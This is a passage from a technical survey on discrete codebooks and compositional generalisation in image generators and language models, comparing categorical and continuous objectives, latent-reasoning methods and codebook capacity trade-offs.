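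The main test uses Shapes2D, a set of simple pictures from an earlier study of diffusion models, *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. Each picture shows a circle or triangle that is red or blue and large or small. The generators train on four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one attribute. Three of the held-out objects, such as the large blue triangle, differ from the nearest training object in one attribute, and the fourth, the small blue triangle, differs in two. A separate classifier, trained on all eight objects, checks whether a generated picture has all three intended attributes.

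### Results on held-out objects

DiT drew the new objects as accurately as the familiar ones, while MaskGIT almost never drew the small blue triangle:

| Generator | Familiar objects | One attribute away | Two attributes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| MaskGIT | 85.6% | 52.4% | 0.7% |

A generator that picked one of the eight objects at random would draw the small blue triangle 12.5% of the time. MaskGIT scored far below that, so it had learned to draw something else when given these labels.

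The curves show by far the largest improvement from MaskGIT to GIVT, when the generator stops predicting code numbers. Introducing diffusion, in the step from GIVT to MAR, adds less. MAR generalises well even though it hides parts of the picture, so hiding does not explain MaskGIT's failure either.

However, GIVT replaces MaskGIT's code numbers with unrounded vectors in both the input and the output. Testing a generator that receives unrounded vectors but predicts code numbers would help to separate the effects of these two changes.

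Farid and colleagues also tested simpler explanations. They varied MaskGIT's learning rate, depth, batch size and length of training, but it failed on the small blue triangle every time. Filling in the codes in random order, instead of starting with the most confident predictions, reduced its average accuracy on new objects from 39.5% to 28.8%.

They then trained two generators that produce a picture one piece at a time in a fixed order, much as a language model writes text. The one that predicted code numbers scored 38.5% on objects one attribute away and 6.2% on the small blue triangle, while the continuous one scored 64.1% and 46.9%. The continuous generator still did much worse on new objects than on familiar ones, where it scored 90.2%, so a continuous objective does not guarantee recombination. Similarly, *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* reports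 that diffusion models can sometimes, but not always, draw more objects than they saw in training.

The pattern was the same on Shapes3D, where Farid and colleagues varied ten colours, three shapes and eight sizes. DiT scored 100% on every group of combinations. MaskGIT scored at least 94% on the familiar groups, between 59% and 79% on groups one attribute away from them, and 30% on the group two attributes away.

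The evidence from photographs of faces was weaker. The attributes were gender, hair colour and smiling, and the researchers checked whether the real photograph most similar to each generated face had the intended combination. For the combination two attributes away, it did for 27% of DiT's faces and 21% of MaskGIT's, but with only 100 faces from each model, this difference could easily be chance. The difference was clearer when they used the five most similar photographs, with 36% for DiT and 16% for MaskGIT.

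### Receiving codes and predicting them

DiT eventually handled new combinations about equally well whether its tokeniser was a VQ-VAE or a continuous autoencoder. With the VQ-VAE, the ability appeared more suddenly during training, and the results depended more on the learning rate.

In most of these runs, DiT received the VQ-VAE's vectors from just before rounding, so this is weaker evidence about codes than it seems. Those runs compare two ways of training a tokeniser, both of which give the generator unrounded vectors. The exception was CLEVRER-Kubric, a set of simulated videos of colliding objects, where DiT received the actual codes, each represented by a learned vector, and could still generate new combinations. The direct evidence that a continuous generator can work with rounded inputs therefore comes from one dataset.

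The photograph generator of Lavoie and colleagues only appears to contradict these findings, because it receives discrete codes but is itself a diffusion model. It still shows that a network can use codes without having to predict their index numbers.

A network that predicts symbols can still generalise, as the arithmetic network of Altabaa and colleagues shows. Each of that network's symbols had a single meaning, but MaskGIT's codes describe patches of a picture, so one code may combine a colour with part of a shape.

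Gradients may explain why this matters, although Farid and colleagues do not test that conjecture. Suppose each code is a single number, the correct code is 1.0, and two wrong ones are 1.1 and 5.0. If a network gives the correct code a probability of 10% and one of the wrong codes 90%, its categorical loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, whichever wrong code gets the 90%. A network that predicts the number itself and is trained with squared error has a loss of 0.01 for an answer of 1.1 and 16 for an answer of 5.0. Its gradient is proportional to the error, so each update depends on how close the answer was to the correct code.

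With the categorical loss, the gradient for the score of any wrong code equals the probability the network gave to that code, regardless of how similar the code is to the correct one. If a code is never correct in training, the gradient can only push its score down.

Suppose a patch containing the corner of a blue triangle has its own code. No training picture contains a blue triangle, so MaskGIT learns to give that code a low probability. A continuous generator does not choose from a fixed list of codes, and might reach the right vector by combining what it learned from blue circles and red triangles. Researchers could test this by counting how often the new objects need codes that were never correct in training.

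Some theorems guarantee that a generator will handle new combinations of attributes correctly if, among other conditions, its output changes smoothly with those attributes. Choosing a code number is not smooth, so the theorems do not cover MaskGIT. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that categorical networks must fail.

### Adding a continuous objective

If the categorical objective causes the failure, adding a continuous one should help. Farid and colleagues tested this with JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). At several of MaskGIT's middle layers, a small extra network predicts the latent vectors for one part of the picture from those for another part. The added loss is the squared error of this prediction. MaskGIT still predicts code numbers and generates pictures in the same way.

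The added loss clearly improved MaskGIT's accuracy on the small blue triangle, but MaskGIT still scored below the continuous generators. On the simulated videos, the best accuracy for the combination two attributes away ranged from 26% to 56%, depending on which layers received the added loss. Farid and colleagues chose the layers by comparing these scores, so the highest figure is somewhat inflated. In the test with five similar photographs, MaskGIT's score rose from 16% to 27%, compared with 36% for DiT.

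The extra loss also seems to separate the attributes inside the network. Farid and colleagues identified neurons associated with colour and switched them off. In the version with the extra loss, accuracy fell 38 points for combinations that differed in colour, but only 5 for those that differed in shape. In ordinary MaskGIT, it fell 18 and 15 points, so the same neurons mattered for both attributes. Switching off the neurons for shape gave a similar result.

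### Coarse and missing labels

The labels a generator receives can matter as much as its objective. In DiT's best results on Shapes2D, the labels gave the exact hue and size of each object. Farid and colleagues also tried coarse labels, which indicated only whether an object was red or blue and large or small, and results on new objects became less reliable. In another version, they left out each label 10% of the time during training. The model then failed completely on several new objects, even though it received every label when generating images. Results were worst when the labels were both coarse and sometimes missing in training.

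They found a similar effect when they replaced the labels with written descriptions, which a pretrained network converted into vectors. DiT scored as follows:

| Labels in training | Familiar objects | One attribute away | Two attributes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact attributes | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Full descriptions | 74.2% | 71.4% | 48.4% |
| Partial descriptions | 76.6% | 62.5% | 1.6% |

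Full descriptions also made DiT worse at drawing familiar objects, so the first drop is partly a general loss of accuracy. Leaving words out did not make DiT worse at drawing familiar objects, but its accuracy on the small blue triangle fell almost to zero.

This may be because the only triangle in the training set is large and red. When the colour label is missing, "red" is always the right guess for a triangle, so the generator benefits from learning to infer colour from shape. It may keep doing so even when the label is "blue", which would explain a typical error, drawing a large red triangle instead of a large blue one. Captions of real photographs leave out most of what the picture shows, so generators trained on them have the same problem.

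### Driving videos and playing cards

To test more realistic material, Farid and colleagues trained two versions of a driving model on videos recorded in Tokyo. One predicts code numbers, like MaskGIT, and the other uses diffusion, like DiT. The training clips included left turns by day and right turns at night, but no right turns by day or left turns at night. Each model saw the first seven frames of a clip and generated the next thirty. A generated clip counted as correct if the most similar real clip had the intended turn and time of day. This would happen about 17% of the time by chance.

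The diffusion version was correct for 47% of the right turns by day and 43% of the left turns at night. The discrete version was correct for 18% and 14%, no better than chance. When it should have shown a right turn by day, it usually produced a daytime scene without the right turn. The most similar real clip showed a left turn by day in 38% of cases and driving straight ahead by day in 26%.

However, these scores do not measure recombination alone, because the discrete version generated much worse videos in general. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real videos, where lower is better, the discrete version scored 2,321 on familiar combinations and the diffusion version scored 730. On new combinations, they scored 3,198 and 2,258 respectively. The discrete version's videos of familiar combinations were therefore slightly less realistic than the diffusion version's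 videos of new ones.

The other test used language. Llama-3.2, a language model, received four playing cards and had to write a formula that used each card once and equalled a target number. For example, an ace, a jack, a five and a nine make 24 as (11 + 9) + (5 − 1). One special rule restricted the target, and another doubled the value of red cards. The model was trained on problems that used one rule at a time, then tested on problems that used both.

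One version of the model reasoned by ordinary chain-of-thought, and the other used Coconut, a method whose intermediate steps are continuous latent vectors. Averaged over three training runs, the Coconut version solved 12.33% of the 500 test problems and the chain-of-thought version solved 4.87%.

Both scores are low, and Farid and colleagues call the result preliminary. Without scores on single-rule problems, it is unclear whether continuous thoughts helped the model combine the rules or just made it better at card arithmetic. Both versions also had to write the final formula in ordinary tokens, so the experiment compares ways of passing on intermediate results. Unlike the image experiments, it does not compare a categorical objective with a continuous one for the output.

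### Scale without a bottleneck

All these experiments are attempts to find the right design or objective. A rival view is that ordinary networks can learn to recombine parts without a bottleneck or any other special structure, if they are large enough and have suitable training data. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) tested this view on plain fully connected networks in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*.

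The main test builds each task from modules, which are tables of weights. Adding a few modules in varying proportions gives the weights of a small network. The network being trained receives an input and a description of the task, and has to predict the small network's output. The test tasks use combinations of modules that did not occur in training.

With 16 modules and up to three in each task, the trained networks scored an R² of 0.95 to 1.00 (1 is perfect) on new combinations. This held for six kinds of task description, including a list of the modules, an instruction in English and a set of worked examples, though some of the more complicated descriptions required larger networks. Larger families of tasks required more training tasks, but a smaller share of the possible combinations.

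One might expect a larger network to memorise its training tasks. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of modules in each task, so memorising them all soon becomes very expensive. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can compute every task to within an error of ε using a number of neurons proportional to

1/√ε + M

where M is the number of modules. Doubling the number of modules therefore at most doubles the neurons required. This resembles the saving from a factored code, which needs 30 codes instead of 1,000, but it requires no codebook. The proof shows only that such a network exists, and it remains an open question when training is certain to find it.

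The training data must also include every module, and the modules must not fall into groups that never mix. If red and blue occurred only with circles and squares, and green and yellow only with stars and triangles, the data could not determine how the two groups combine. Redhardt and colleagues show that different families of tasks can then produce identical training data, so no network is guaranteed to learn the right one. Accuracy also fell noticeably when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

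The four training objects in Shapes2D meet the first two conditions, since every colour, shape and size appears and all four objects are linked by shared attributes. MaskGIT still failed when trained on them, so these two conditions alone are not enough. But Shapes2D has only two values for each attribute, far from the large scale that Redhardt and colleagues recommend.

The second test also qualifies the case against categorical objectives. A network trained with a categorical loss had to choose actions in a grid world according to a combination of preferences. It chose correctly up to 92% of the time for new combinations, and 82% to 84% of the time with the more complicated descriptions. This fits the gradient-based explanation if every action is often the correct answer in training, which a code for part of a blue triangle is not.

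In the networks that succeeded, a linear predictor could identify the modules in a task from the latent vectors. Some of the networks that failed received the modules as separate inputs but lost this separation in later layers, much like the decoder of Liang and colleagues.

The first version of the paper, posted in July 2025, was titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*. The later, more cautious title suits the evidence better. Redhardt and colleagues point out that they could control which combinations occurred only because they generated the data themselves, and that the parts that make up real data are mostly unknown.

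### Variety in the training data

The image classifiers of Uselis and colleagues, described earlier, went through three phases as the share of attribute combinations in training grew. Below about 10%, even a new classifier trained on every combination could not reliably identify the attributes from the network's latent vectors. Between 25% and 75%, the new classifier could identify them perfectly, but the original network got only 60% to 80% of new combinations right. Above 75%, the original network did well on new combinations, and each latent vector was close to a sum of one part per attribute.

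In the middle phase, the networks contained all the attributes but arranged them differently for different combinations, so their own classifiers could not apply what they had learned to new combinations. Containing the right information is therefore not enough. A discrete bottleneck is supposed to provide the consistent arrangement that these networks developed only with varied data.

Training on a high share of the combinations may matter less when there are more parts to combine. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a robot that learns to carry out commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. After training on a third of the possible commands, it succeeded on 85.1% of new commands when the vocabulary had six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, but on 29% when it had four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns.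 The robot trained on 60 commands with the larger vocabulary and 16 with the smaller one, so the improvement may come from the variety of words, the number of commands or both.

The robot succeeded with a much smaller share of the combinations than the image classifiers needed. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that a command lists its parts, whereas a classifier has to identify the parts of an image from its pixels. Most of the networks that Redhardt and colleagues trained also received a description that specified the parts.

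Large pretrained image models have only some of the structure that Uselis and colleagues found in their best networks. The researchers estimated a vector for each attribute value in CLIP and DINOv2, using two combinations per value, then used these vectors to classify the remaining combinations. On every dataset, the best model was over 90% accurate for at least one attribute, but no model was perfect. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape.

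Ordinary web data may not be varied enough to close this gap. Uselis and colleagues counted how often adjective-noun pairs occur in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned pictures, and found that most never do. The missing or very rare pairs include "tiny seat" and "melted apple", although the individual words are common.

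## Codebooks inside language models

A language model reads and writes discrete tokens, which already act as a kind of bottleneck between steps. But a Transformer also stores the latent vectors it computed at earlier positions, and later positions read them through attention, so it can pass on intermediate results that its written tokens do not express. These vectors are continuous, and each usually mixes many pieces of information. Some researchers have put codebooks inside language models to separate those pieces, and others use codes to shorten the model's written reasoning.

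### Sums of codes at each layer

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, added codebooks to existing language models and then trained them further. Each codebook compares the latent vector with its codes by direction, ignoring length. The network picks the k closest codes and passes on their sum:

output = Σ<sub>i∈S</sub> c<sub>i</sub>

Here S is the set of chosen codes. With k = 1, this is much like ordinary vector quantisation. With a larger k, a code for dragons and a code for sadness could together represent a sad dragon, so the codebook would not need an entry for the pair. In principle, this reduces the number of entries needed, as a factored code does, without giving each attribute its own head.

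The method uses the straight-through estimator and a loss that pulls the chosen codes towards the latent vectors. It has no commitment loss, because Tamkin and colleagues found that pulling the latent vectors towards the codes could damage the model's abilities.

Each Transformer layer has two halves: attention, and a feedforward block that processes each position by itself. The codebooks can go on the output of either half. The largest model had 24 layers and 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers). It predicted the next token of Wikipedia text with the following accuracy:

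| Model | Codebooks on | Codes added up | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | None | None | 50.5% |
| 410 million | Attention | 64 | 48.4% |
| 410 million | Attention | 8 | 46.7% |
| 410 million | Feedforward | 100 | 42.5% |
| 160 million | None | None | 46.8% |

With eight codes, the model was no more accurate than a model less than half its size without codebooks, though Tamkin and colleagues call the loss in accuracy modest. The accuracy of a one-layer model trained on children's stories fell less, from 59.3% to 57.9% with eight codes.

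The codes make the model easier to control. Tamkin and colleagues trained a small Transformer on sequences from a finite state machine with 100 states, each written as two digits. Its feedforward blocks had only 128 output numbers each, yet individual codes learned to represent individual states. When such a code was active, the machine was in the matching state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing the codes in the feedforward blocks with those of another state shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to that state.

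However, this model passed on only one code per codebook, and only 63.7% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 96.8% without codebooks. Adding up 128 codes raised this to 95.8%. Rounding only the attention outputs barely lowered the share of valid transitions (to 96.4%), so most of the drop came from the feedforward blocks.

Codes also steered the models trained on ordinary text. For example, switching on the codes for dragons at every step produced text about dragons. These experiments measure prediction and control, but they do not show whether a code for a topic and a code for a mood would combine correctly if that topic and mood had never appeared together in the training text.

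### Predicting four tokens at a time

In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) use a codebook to give the model a second thing to predict. Their network, ConceptLM, averages the latent vectors of four consecutive tokens into one "concept". It splits each concept into heads and learns 64 codes for each head. Two extra Transformer layers predict the next concept, and the model adds this prediction to its latent vectors before it predicts the next tokens.

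For each head, ConceptLM computes a weight for every code and passes on the weighted sum rather than a single code. It is trained to minimise the squared error between the predicted concept and the unrounded one. Unlike MaskGIT, it therefore penalises near misses less than large errors, but it also never rounds away small errors. *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for reasoning, in which attention reads a codebook and passes on soft mixtures of its entries.

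Liu, Song and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, based on two older designs, GPT-2 and Pythia. They compared ConceptLM with ordinary models and, for GPT-2, with ordinary models that had two extra layers. A third baseline, ContextLM, also works with groups of tokens but has no codebook and no explicit concept to predict. These are the average scores on nine standard tests of language and common sense:

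| Model | GPT-2, 774 million | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Pythia, 160 million | Pythia, 410 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.8% | 43.9% | 40.3% | 47.5% |
| Two extra layers | 42.8% | 43.5% | not tested | not tested |
| ContextLM | 43.9% | 45.0% | 42.0% | 48.2% |
| ConceptLM | 44.0% | 45.1% | 42.9% | 48.3% |

ConceptLM beats the ordinary models at every size, but ContextLM gets most of that gain without codes. Their scores are within half a point of each other at every size except 160 million parameters. Liu, Song and colleagues attribute ConceptLM's generalisation to its stable discrete vocabulary, but these scores provide little support for that explanation.

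The paper also adds the method to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model and trains it on a further 9.6 billion tokens. The resulting model averaged 47.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 47.5% for the original model after the same additional training. The paper emphasises a larger gain of 0.4 points over a version with two extra ordinary layers.

None of these benchmarks holds out combinations of familiar parts. ConceptLM's advantage grew when the training sequences were lengthened from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which shows that it makes good use of long training texts, but not that it can handle texts longer than those it was trained on.

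### Codes instead of written reasoning

Writing out a solution improves a language model's answers, but the model has to produce the text one token at a time. Latent reasoning replaces some or all of that text with a shorter series of vectors or codes.

In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a VQ-VAE to compress every 16 tokens of a written solution into one of 1,024 codes. They then trained language models on solutions that switched from codes to words at a random point. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 averaged 37.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 33.4% after training on fully written solutions. But when codes replaced the whole solution, the average was 15.0%.

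Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, replace the whole solution. They call their method Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR) and describe it as the first to turn latent reasoning into discrete tokens, although Su and colleagues had already done this for part of each solution. It works as follows:

1. A program draws the written solution as a picture, and an image encoder designed for reading documents compresses the picture into a few vectors.
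2. Vector quantisation rounds each of these to one of 10,000 codes. A decoder learns to recover the text from the codes, and some added noise helps to prevent codebook collapse.
3. The codes join the language model's vocabulary, and the model learns to write a series of codes followed by the answer.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. It also rewards codes whose decoded text leads a second model to the correct answer.

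Chang and colleagues tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-4B. Render-of-Thought, the best continuous baseline, also learns from pictures of written solutions but does not round its vectors. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and GSM-Hard repeats them with larger numbers. The average also includes two easier problem sets.

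| Reasoning | Average length | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.2% | 9.5% | 47.8% |
| Written | 108 tokens | 81.2% | 53.4% | 79.3% |
| Render-of-Thought | 32 vectors | 37.8% | 14.1% | 55.4% |
| DLR, before reinforcement learning | 5 codes | 48.0% | 14.7% | 57.3% |
| DLR, after reinforcement learning | 5 codes | 63.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

The codes are very short, but reasoning with them is far less accurate than written reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, DLR leads the continuous method by only 1.9 points, and the other 5.9 points of its lead come from the extra training. Discreteness may still contribute to that gain, because standard reinforcement learning needs the probability of each choice, which a model can provide for codes in the same way as for words.

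GSM-Hard comes closest to a test of new combinations, since it puts unfamiliar numbers into familiar problems. Chang and colleagues argue that the codes act as stable anchors and prevent drift. Yet DLR's accuracy on GSM-Hard is only 29% of its accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 37% for Render-of-Thought, the other latent method, and 66% for written reasoning. DLR still scores higher than Render-of-Thought on both datasets.

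The decoded text is also an unreliable guide to how the model reached its answer. In one GSM-Hard problem, a lemon tree grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, and the model must work out when the tree will start to earn money. The model correctly answers one year, but the decoded reasoning never mentions the number of lemons and multiplies the cost of planting the tree by the price of a lemon.

### A vocabulary of 64 new tokens

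In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) add 64 meaningless tokens to a language model's vocabulary instead of compressing text into a codebook. They train the model to write up to 128 of these tokens before it answers. At first, the model has access to a written solution while it processes the new tokens, but the answer can draw only on the question and the new tokens' positions. Later training removes the written solution, and reinforcement learning then rewards good answers.

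This first stage is not strictly a discrete bottleneck, because the model reads the latent vectors at the new tokens' positions when it produces the answer, and these vectors can carry continuous information from the written solution.

With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the method scored 90.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, using an average of 144 tokens, including the answer. The same model trained to reason in words scored 92.6% with 1,671 tokens. On the harder AIME problems, the coded version scored 24.4% and the version that reasons in words scored 25.6%. But the coded version averaged 3,438 tokens on these problems, of which at most 128 can be codes, so it may have done much of its reasoning in the roughly 3,300 ordinary tokens it wrote after the codes.

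Shuffling the new tokens reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, which shows that their order matters. Ramji and colleagues take this as evidence of compositional behaviour, but an unfamiliar sequence could disrupt the model even if no token had a consistent meaning. A stronger test would arrange the tokens in a new order and check whether the answer changes predictably. The main experiments also don't compare discrete tokens with a continuous latent method, so they can't show whether discrete tokens work better.

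### Continuous vectors with words as targets

Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, keep the latent vectors continuous and use discrete tokens only as training targets. Their network, LOTUS, inserts 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25. It then runs these positions through the whole language model repeatedly:

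h<sup>(t)</sup> = f(E + h<sup>(t−1)</sup>)

Here f is the language model, which can also read the question, E holds the learned starting vectors, and h<sup>(t)</sup> holds the latent vectors after round t. After six rounds, the loss compares each block with one step of the written solution, token by token. The model then answers from the latent vectors without converting them to words.

Fan and colleagues tested LOTUS on models with 124 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The largest scored 70.0% on GSM8K, compared with 71.5% for written reasoning and 62.3% for the best continuous baseline that also took six steps in sequence. KaVa, a continuous method that takes only three steps, came closer, trailing written reasoning by 5.8 points. Without the word targets, LOTUS scored 63.3%, so discrete supervision helped even though the network never rounded anything. On GSM-Hard, LOTUS scored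 16.0% and written reasoning 17.0%. The reasoning phase took 133 milliseconds with LOTUS and 339 with written reasoning.

The study also casts doubt on how DLR compares with continuous methods. Both papers report scores for CODI, which trains continuous latent vectors to imitate a model that reasons in words. Both used the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 and the same four problem sets. The averages are:

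| Reasoning | Chang and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 59% | 59% |
| CODI (continuous) | 14% | 55% |
| DLR (codes) | 51% | not tested |
| LOTUS (continuous) | not tested | 57% |

The scores for written reasoning match, so the two setups seem broadly comparable, although details of the training and test sets may differ. Chang and colleagues took their baseline scores from earlier papers, and the CODI scores seem to come from a version that trained badly. DLR would score below both continuous methods if the better scores were used.

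### The missing comparison

No large study seems to have compared learned codes with continuous latent vectors on held-out combinations of reasoning steps. The closest is the small card-arithmetic experiment in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, where continuous reasoning did better than written reasoning, but the experiment did not include learned codes.

LOTUS would be convenient for such a test. Researchers could replace each latent vector between rounds with the embedding of its top-scoring token, much as Altabaa and colleagues did in their arithmetic network, and leave everything else the same. This might not help, because the replacement would often discard a correct token that ranked just below the top. After the final round, the top-scoring token matches the written solution at 70.9% of positions, and the correct token is among the top five at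 85.8%.

It could also discard other valid ways to solve the problem. Fan and colleagues looked for numbers that appear in a correct alternative solution but not in the written one. Such a number was the top-scoring token somewhere in the latent vectors 15.3% of the time, and among the top five 64.0% of the time.

Rounding might help more on problems longer than those in training, where Altabaa and colleagues saw its largest benefit, but this cannot yet be tested with LOTUS. Its six blocks cover all the steps in about 99% of GSM8K solutions, and it generates any remaining steps in ordinary tokens. Running seven rounds instead of six slightly reduced its accuracy, from 70.0% to 69.3%.

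## How much information a codebook lets through

Every discrete bottleneck discards some information. Researchers control how much by choosing the number of heads and the number of codes. G heads with L codes each can pass L<sup>G</sup> messages, or G log<sub>2</sub> L bits. One bit chooses between two options. For example, four heads with 16 codes each can pass 16<sup>4</sup> = 65,536 messages, or 4 × 4 = 16 bits.

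The table shows what happens when either number doubles. The last column is for a latent vector of 32 numbers and one codebook shared by all the heads.

| Heads | Codes | Messages | Bits | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 16 | 128 |
| 4 | 32 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 256 |
| 8 | 16 | 4,294,967,296 | 32 | 64 |

Doubling the size of the codebook adds one bit per head, while doubling the number of heads doubles the total number of bits. More heads also make each code shorter, so the codebook takes less memory. *CodeBind* (2026), which uses codes to align different kinds of data, reports better results with more, shorter segments.

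The capacity for a picture is the sum of the capacities at each position in the grid. The VQ-VAE that turned pictures of 128 by 128 pixels into a 32 by 32 grid of codes, with a codebook of 512, could pass 1,024 × 9 = 9,216 bits per picture. The uncompressed picture takes 393,216 bits, about 43 times as many. These capacities are upper limits, and if a network uses only 64 of its 512 codes, each code carries at most six bits instead of nine.

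### The precision lost by rounding

Suppose a value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the network rounds it to one of n equally spaced levels. Each level covers an interval of width 1/n and sits at its midpoint. The error is then spread evenly between −1/(2n) and 1/(2n), and its mean square is

1/(12n²)

With ten levels, the mean squared error is about 0.0008, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.03. Twenty levels require one more bit and reduce the mean squared error to a quarter of its value.

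Extra precision requires many more codes with a single codebook. For three independent values, going from ten levels each to twenty raises the number of codes from 1,000 to 8,000, but only from 30 to 60 if each value has its own head.

Finer levels also weaken anchoring. With ten levels, rounding can correct errors of up to 0.05 (half the distance between codes), but with twenty it can correct errors of only up to 0.025. Preserving small differences in the input therefore reduces protection against noise of the same size.

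### Too few codes

With too few codes, the bottleneck merges cases that the network must distinguish. The robot-arm pictures have forty positions along each axis, so a head with ten codes would have to use one code for about four neighbouring positions. No decoder could tell those positions apart from that head alone. If two equally common cases need different answers but produce the same message, the network can get at most half of them right. *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning* (2025) proves more generally that restricting a network to a codebook lowers the best performance it can reach, even with unlimited data.

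A very tight limit can also rule out a factored code. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of five colours and five shapes, sent as a string of 0s and 1s. Numbering the 25 combinations takes five bits, since 2<sup>5</sup> = 32. Describing colour and shape separately takes three bits for each, six in total. A five-bit limit therefore rules out the factored code, even though the network would have to remember ten meanings with it instead of 25.

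Their experiment used six attributes with ten values each. Encoding the million combinations takes at least 20 bits, and a factored binary code needs 24, four for each attribute. No network succeeded with 20 bits or fewer. Some of the larger networks succeeded with slightly fewer than 24, but only by mixing the attributes. With 24 bits, the best runs produced perfectly factored codes. So tightening a bottleneck does not always push a network towards separating the attributes, and a bottleneck that is too tight makes a factored code impossible. The extra four bits are needed only because the symbols are binary. Six heads with ten codes each would fit the million combinations exactly.

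### Too many codes

A network with too many codes can store whole combinations, or even single training cases. A 14-bit message is enough to give each of 10,000 training pictures its own code, and the 24 bits that Resnick and colleagues needed for a factored code could do the same for almost 17 million cases. Limiting capacity therefore cannot by itself prevent memorisation in a task with many combinations, because any bottleneck with enough capacity for the factored code also has enough to give every training case its own code.

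Resnick and colleagues expected networks above some size to memorise as a rule, but found no such limit in networks of up to 1.5 million parameters. One run, with 24 bits and about 970,000 parameters, was an exception, with 100% accuracy on training combinations and 0% on held-out ones. Their widest channel was 25 bits. Chaabouni and colleagues tested much wider channels in their sender-receiver games and found that once a channel was wide enough for near-perfect results, widening it further did not harm accuracy on new combinations.

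The case against large codebooks often rests on other measures. *Learning Product Codebooks using Vector Quantized Autoencoders for Image Retrieval* argued in 2018 that higher rates (more bits per picture) improve reconstruction but worsen generalisation. An encoder with few codes has to keep similar pictures close together, whereas one with many can send them to distant codes, which makes them easier to decode. The paper's evidence is a set of plots of handwritten digits, each encoded as two numbers. A codebook of 25 codes gave better reconstruction than a smaller one, but the regions for different digits overlapped more. The paper treats this overlap as a sign of poor generalisation, without measuring performance on new pictures or new combinations. Halving the weight of the codebook and commitment losses made the 25-code plot look better, so the number of codes was not the only cause.

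The paper's other experiment suggests the opposite, that more bits help with unfamiliar photographs, at least up to 64 bits. It used the codes to search for photographs of the same kind as each of 10,000 test photographs. The network had four heads at each of four positions. With 16 codes per head, each head's choice carried 4 bits, for a total of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 bits. The average precision of the search rose from 21.9% at 32 bits to 22.8% at 48 and 23.4% at 64.

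Futami and Fujisawa (2025), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for VQ-VAEs*, give a theoretical reason for caution about large codebooks. They proved an upper bound on the gap between a VQ-VAE's reconstruction error on training images and on new ones. The bound depends on the encoder and the codes but not on the decoder, and both of its main terms grew when they enlarged the codebook in an experiment. A higher bound does not necessarily mean a larger gap, though, and the theorem, like those on discrete communication, assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution.

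The drawback of large codebooks is clearer when a generator has to predict the codes. In *IAR2* (2025), reconstruction kept improving as the codebook grew, but the score for generated pictures, where lower is better, improved from 6.4 with 256 codes to 6.1 with 1,024 and then got worse, because a larger codebook makes the right code harder to predict. Larger generators can use larger codebooks better. *Spherical Leech Quantization for Visual Tokenization and Generation* (2025) found that going from 16,384 codes to 196,560 improved the pictures only when the generator was large, and in *End-to-End Autoregressive Image Generation with 1D Semantic Tokenizer* (2026), a larger generator closed the gap between 4,096 and 16,384 codes. The best codebook size therefore depends on the network that uses the codes. All three papers measure picture quality, so they do not show which size is best for new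 combinations.

### A different capacity for each input

A scene with two objects takes fewer bits to describe than one with ten, so a fixed capacity may be too large for some inputs and too small for others. Dynamic vector quantisation lets the network choose. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization*, give it a pool of N quantisers, each with its own codebook, number of heads G<sub>t</sub> and number of codes L<sub>t</sub>. Each quantiser also has a learned key vector k<sub>t</sub>. A one-layer network f turns the latent vector h into a query, and the probability of choosing quantiser t is

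exp(k<sub>t</sub> · f(h)) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(k<sub>j</sub> · f(h))

Gumbel-softmax then picks one quantiser. The training loss includes a penalty proportional to G<sub>t</sub> ln L<sub>t</sub>, the capacity in nats, because the network might otherwise always pick the largest quantiser. In a hierarchical version, each quantiser rounds the output of the one before it, producing coarser and coarser vectors, and the network picks one of these.

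The theoretical argument extends the bound for DVNC. It favours the dynamic method if the training loss is no higher than with a fixed bottleneck and

Σ<sub>t</sub> w<sub>t</sub> √(G<sub>t</sub> ln L<sub>t</sub>) < √(G ln L)

where w<sub>t</sub> is the share of training examples that use quantiser t, and G and L describe the fixed bottleneck. Suppose the fixed bottleneck has four heads with 256 codes each, so the right side is 4.7. If three quarters of the examples can use a single head with 16 codes and the rest need the full size, the left side is only 2.4.

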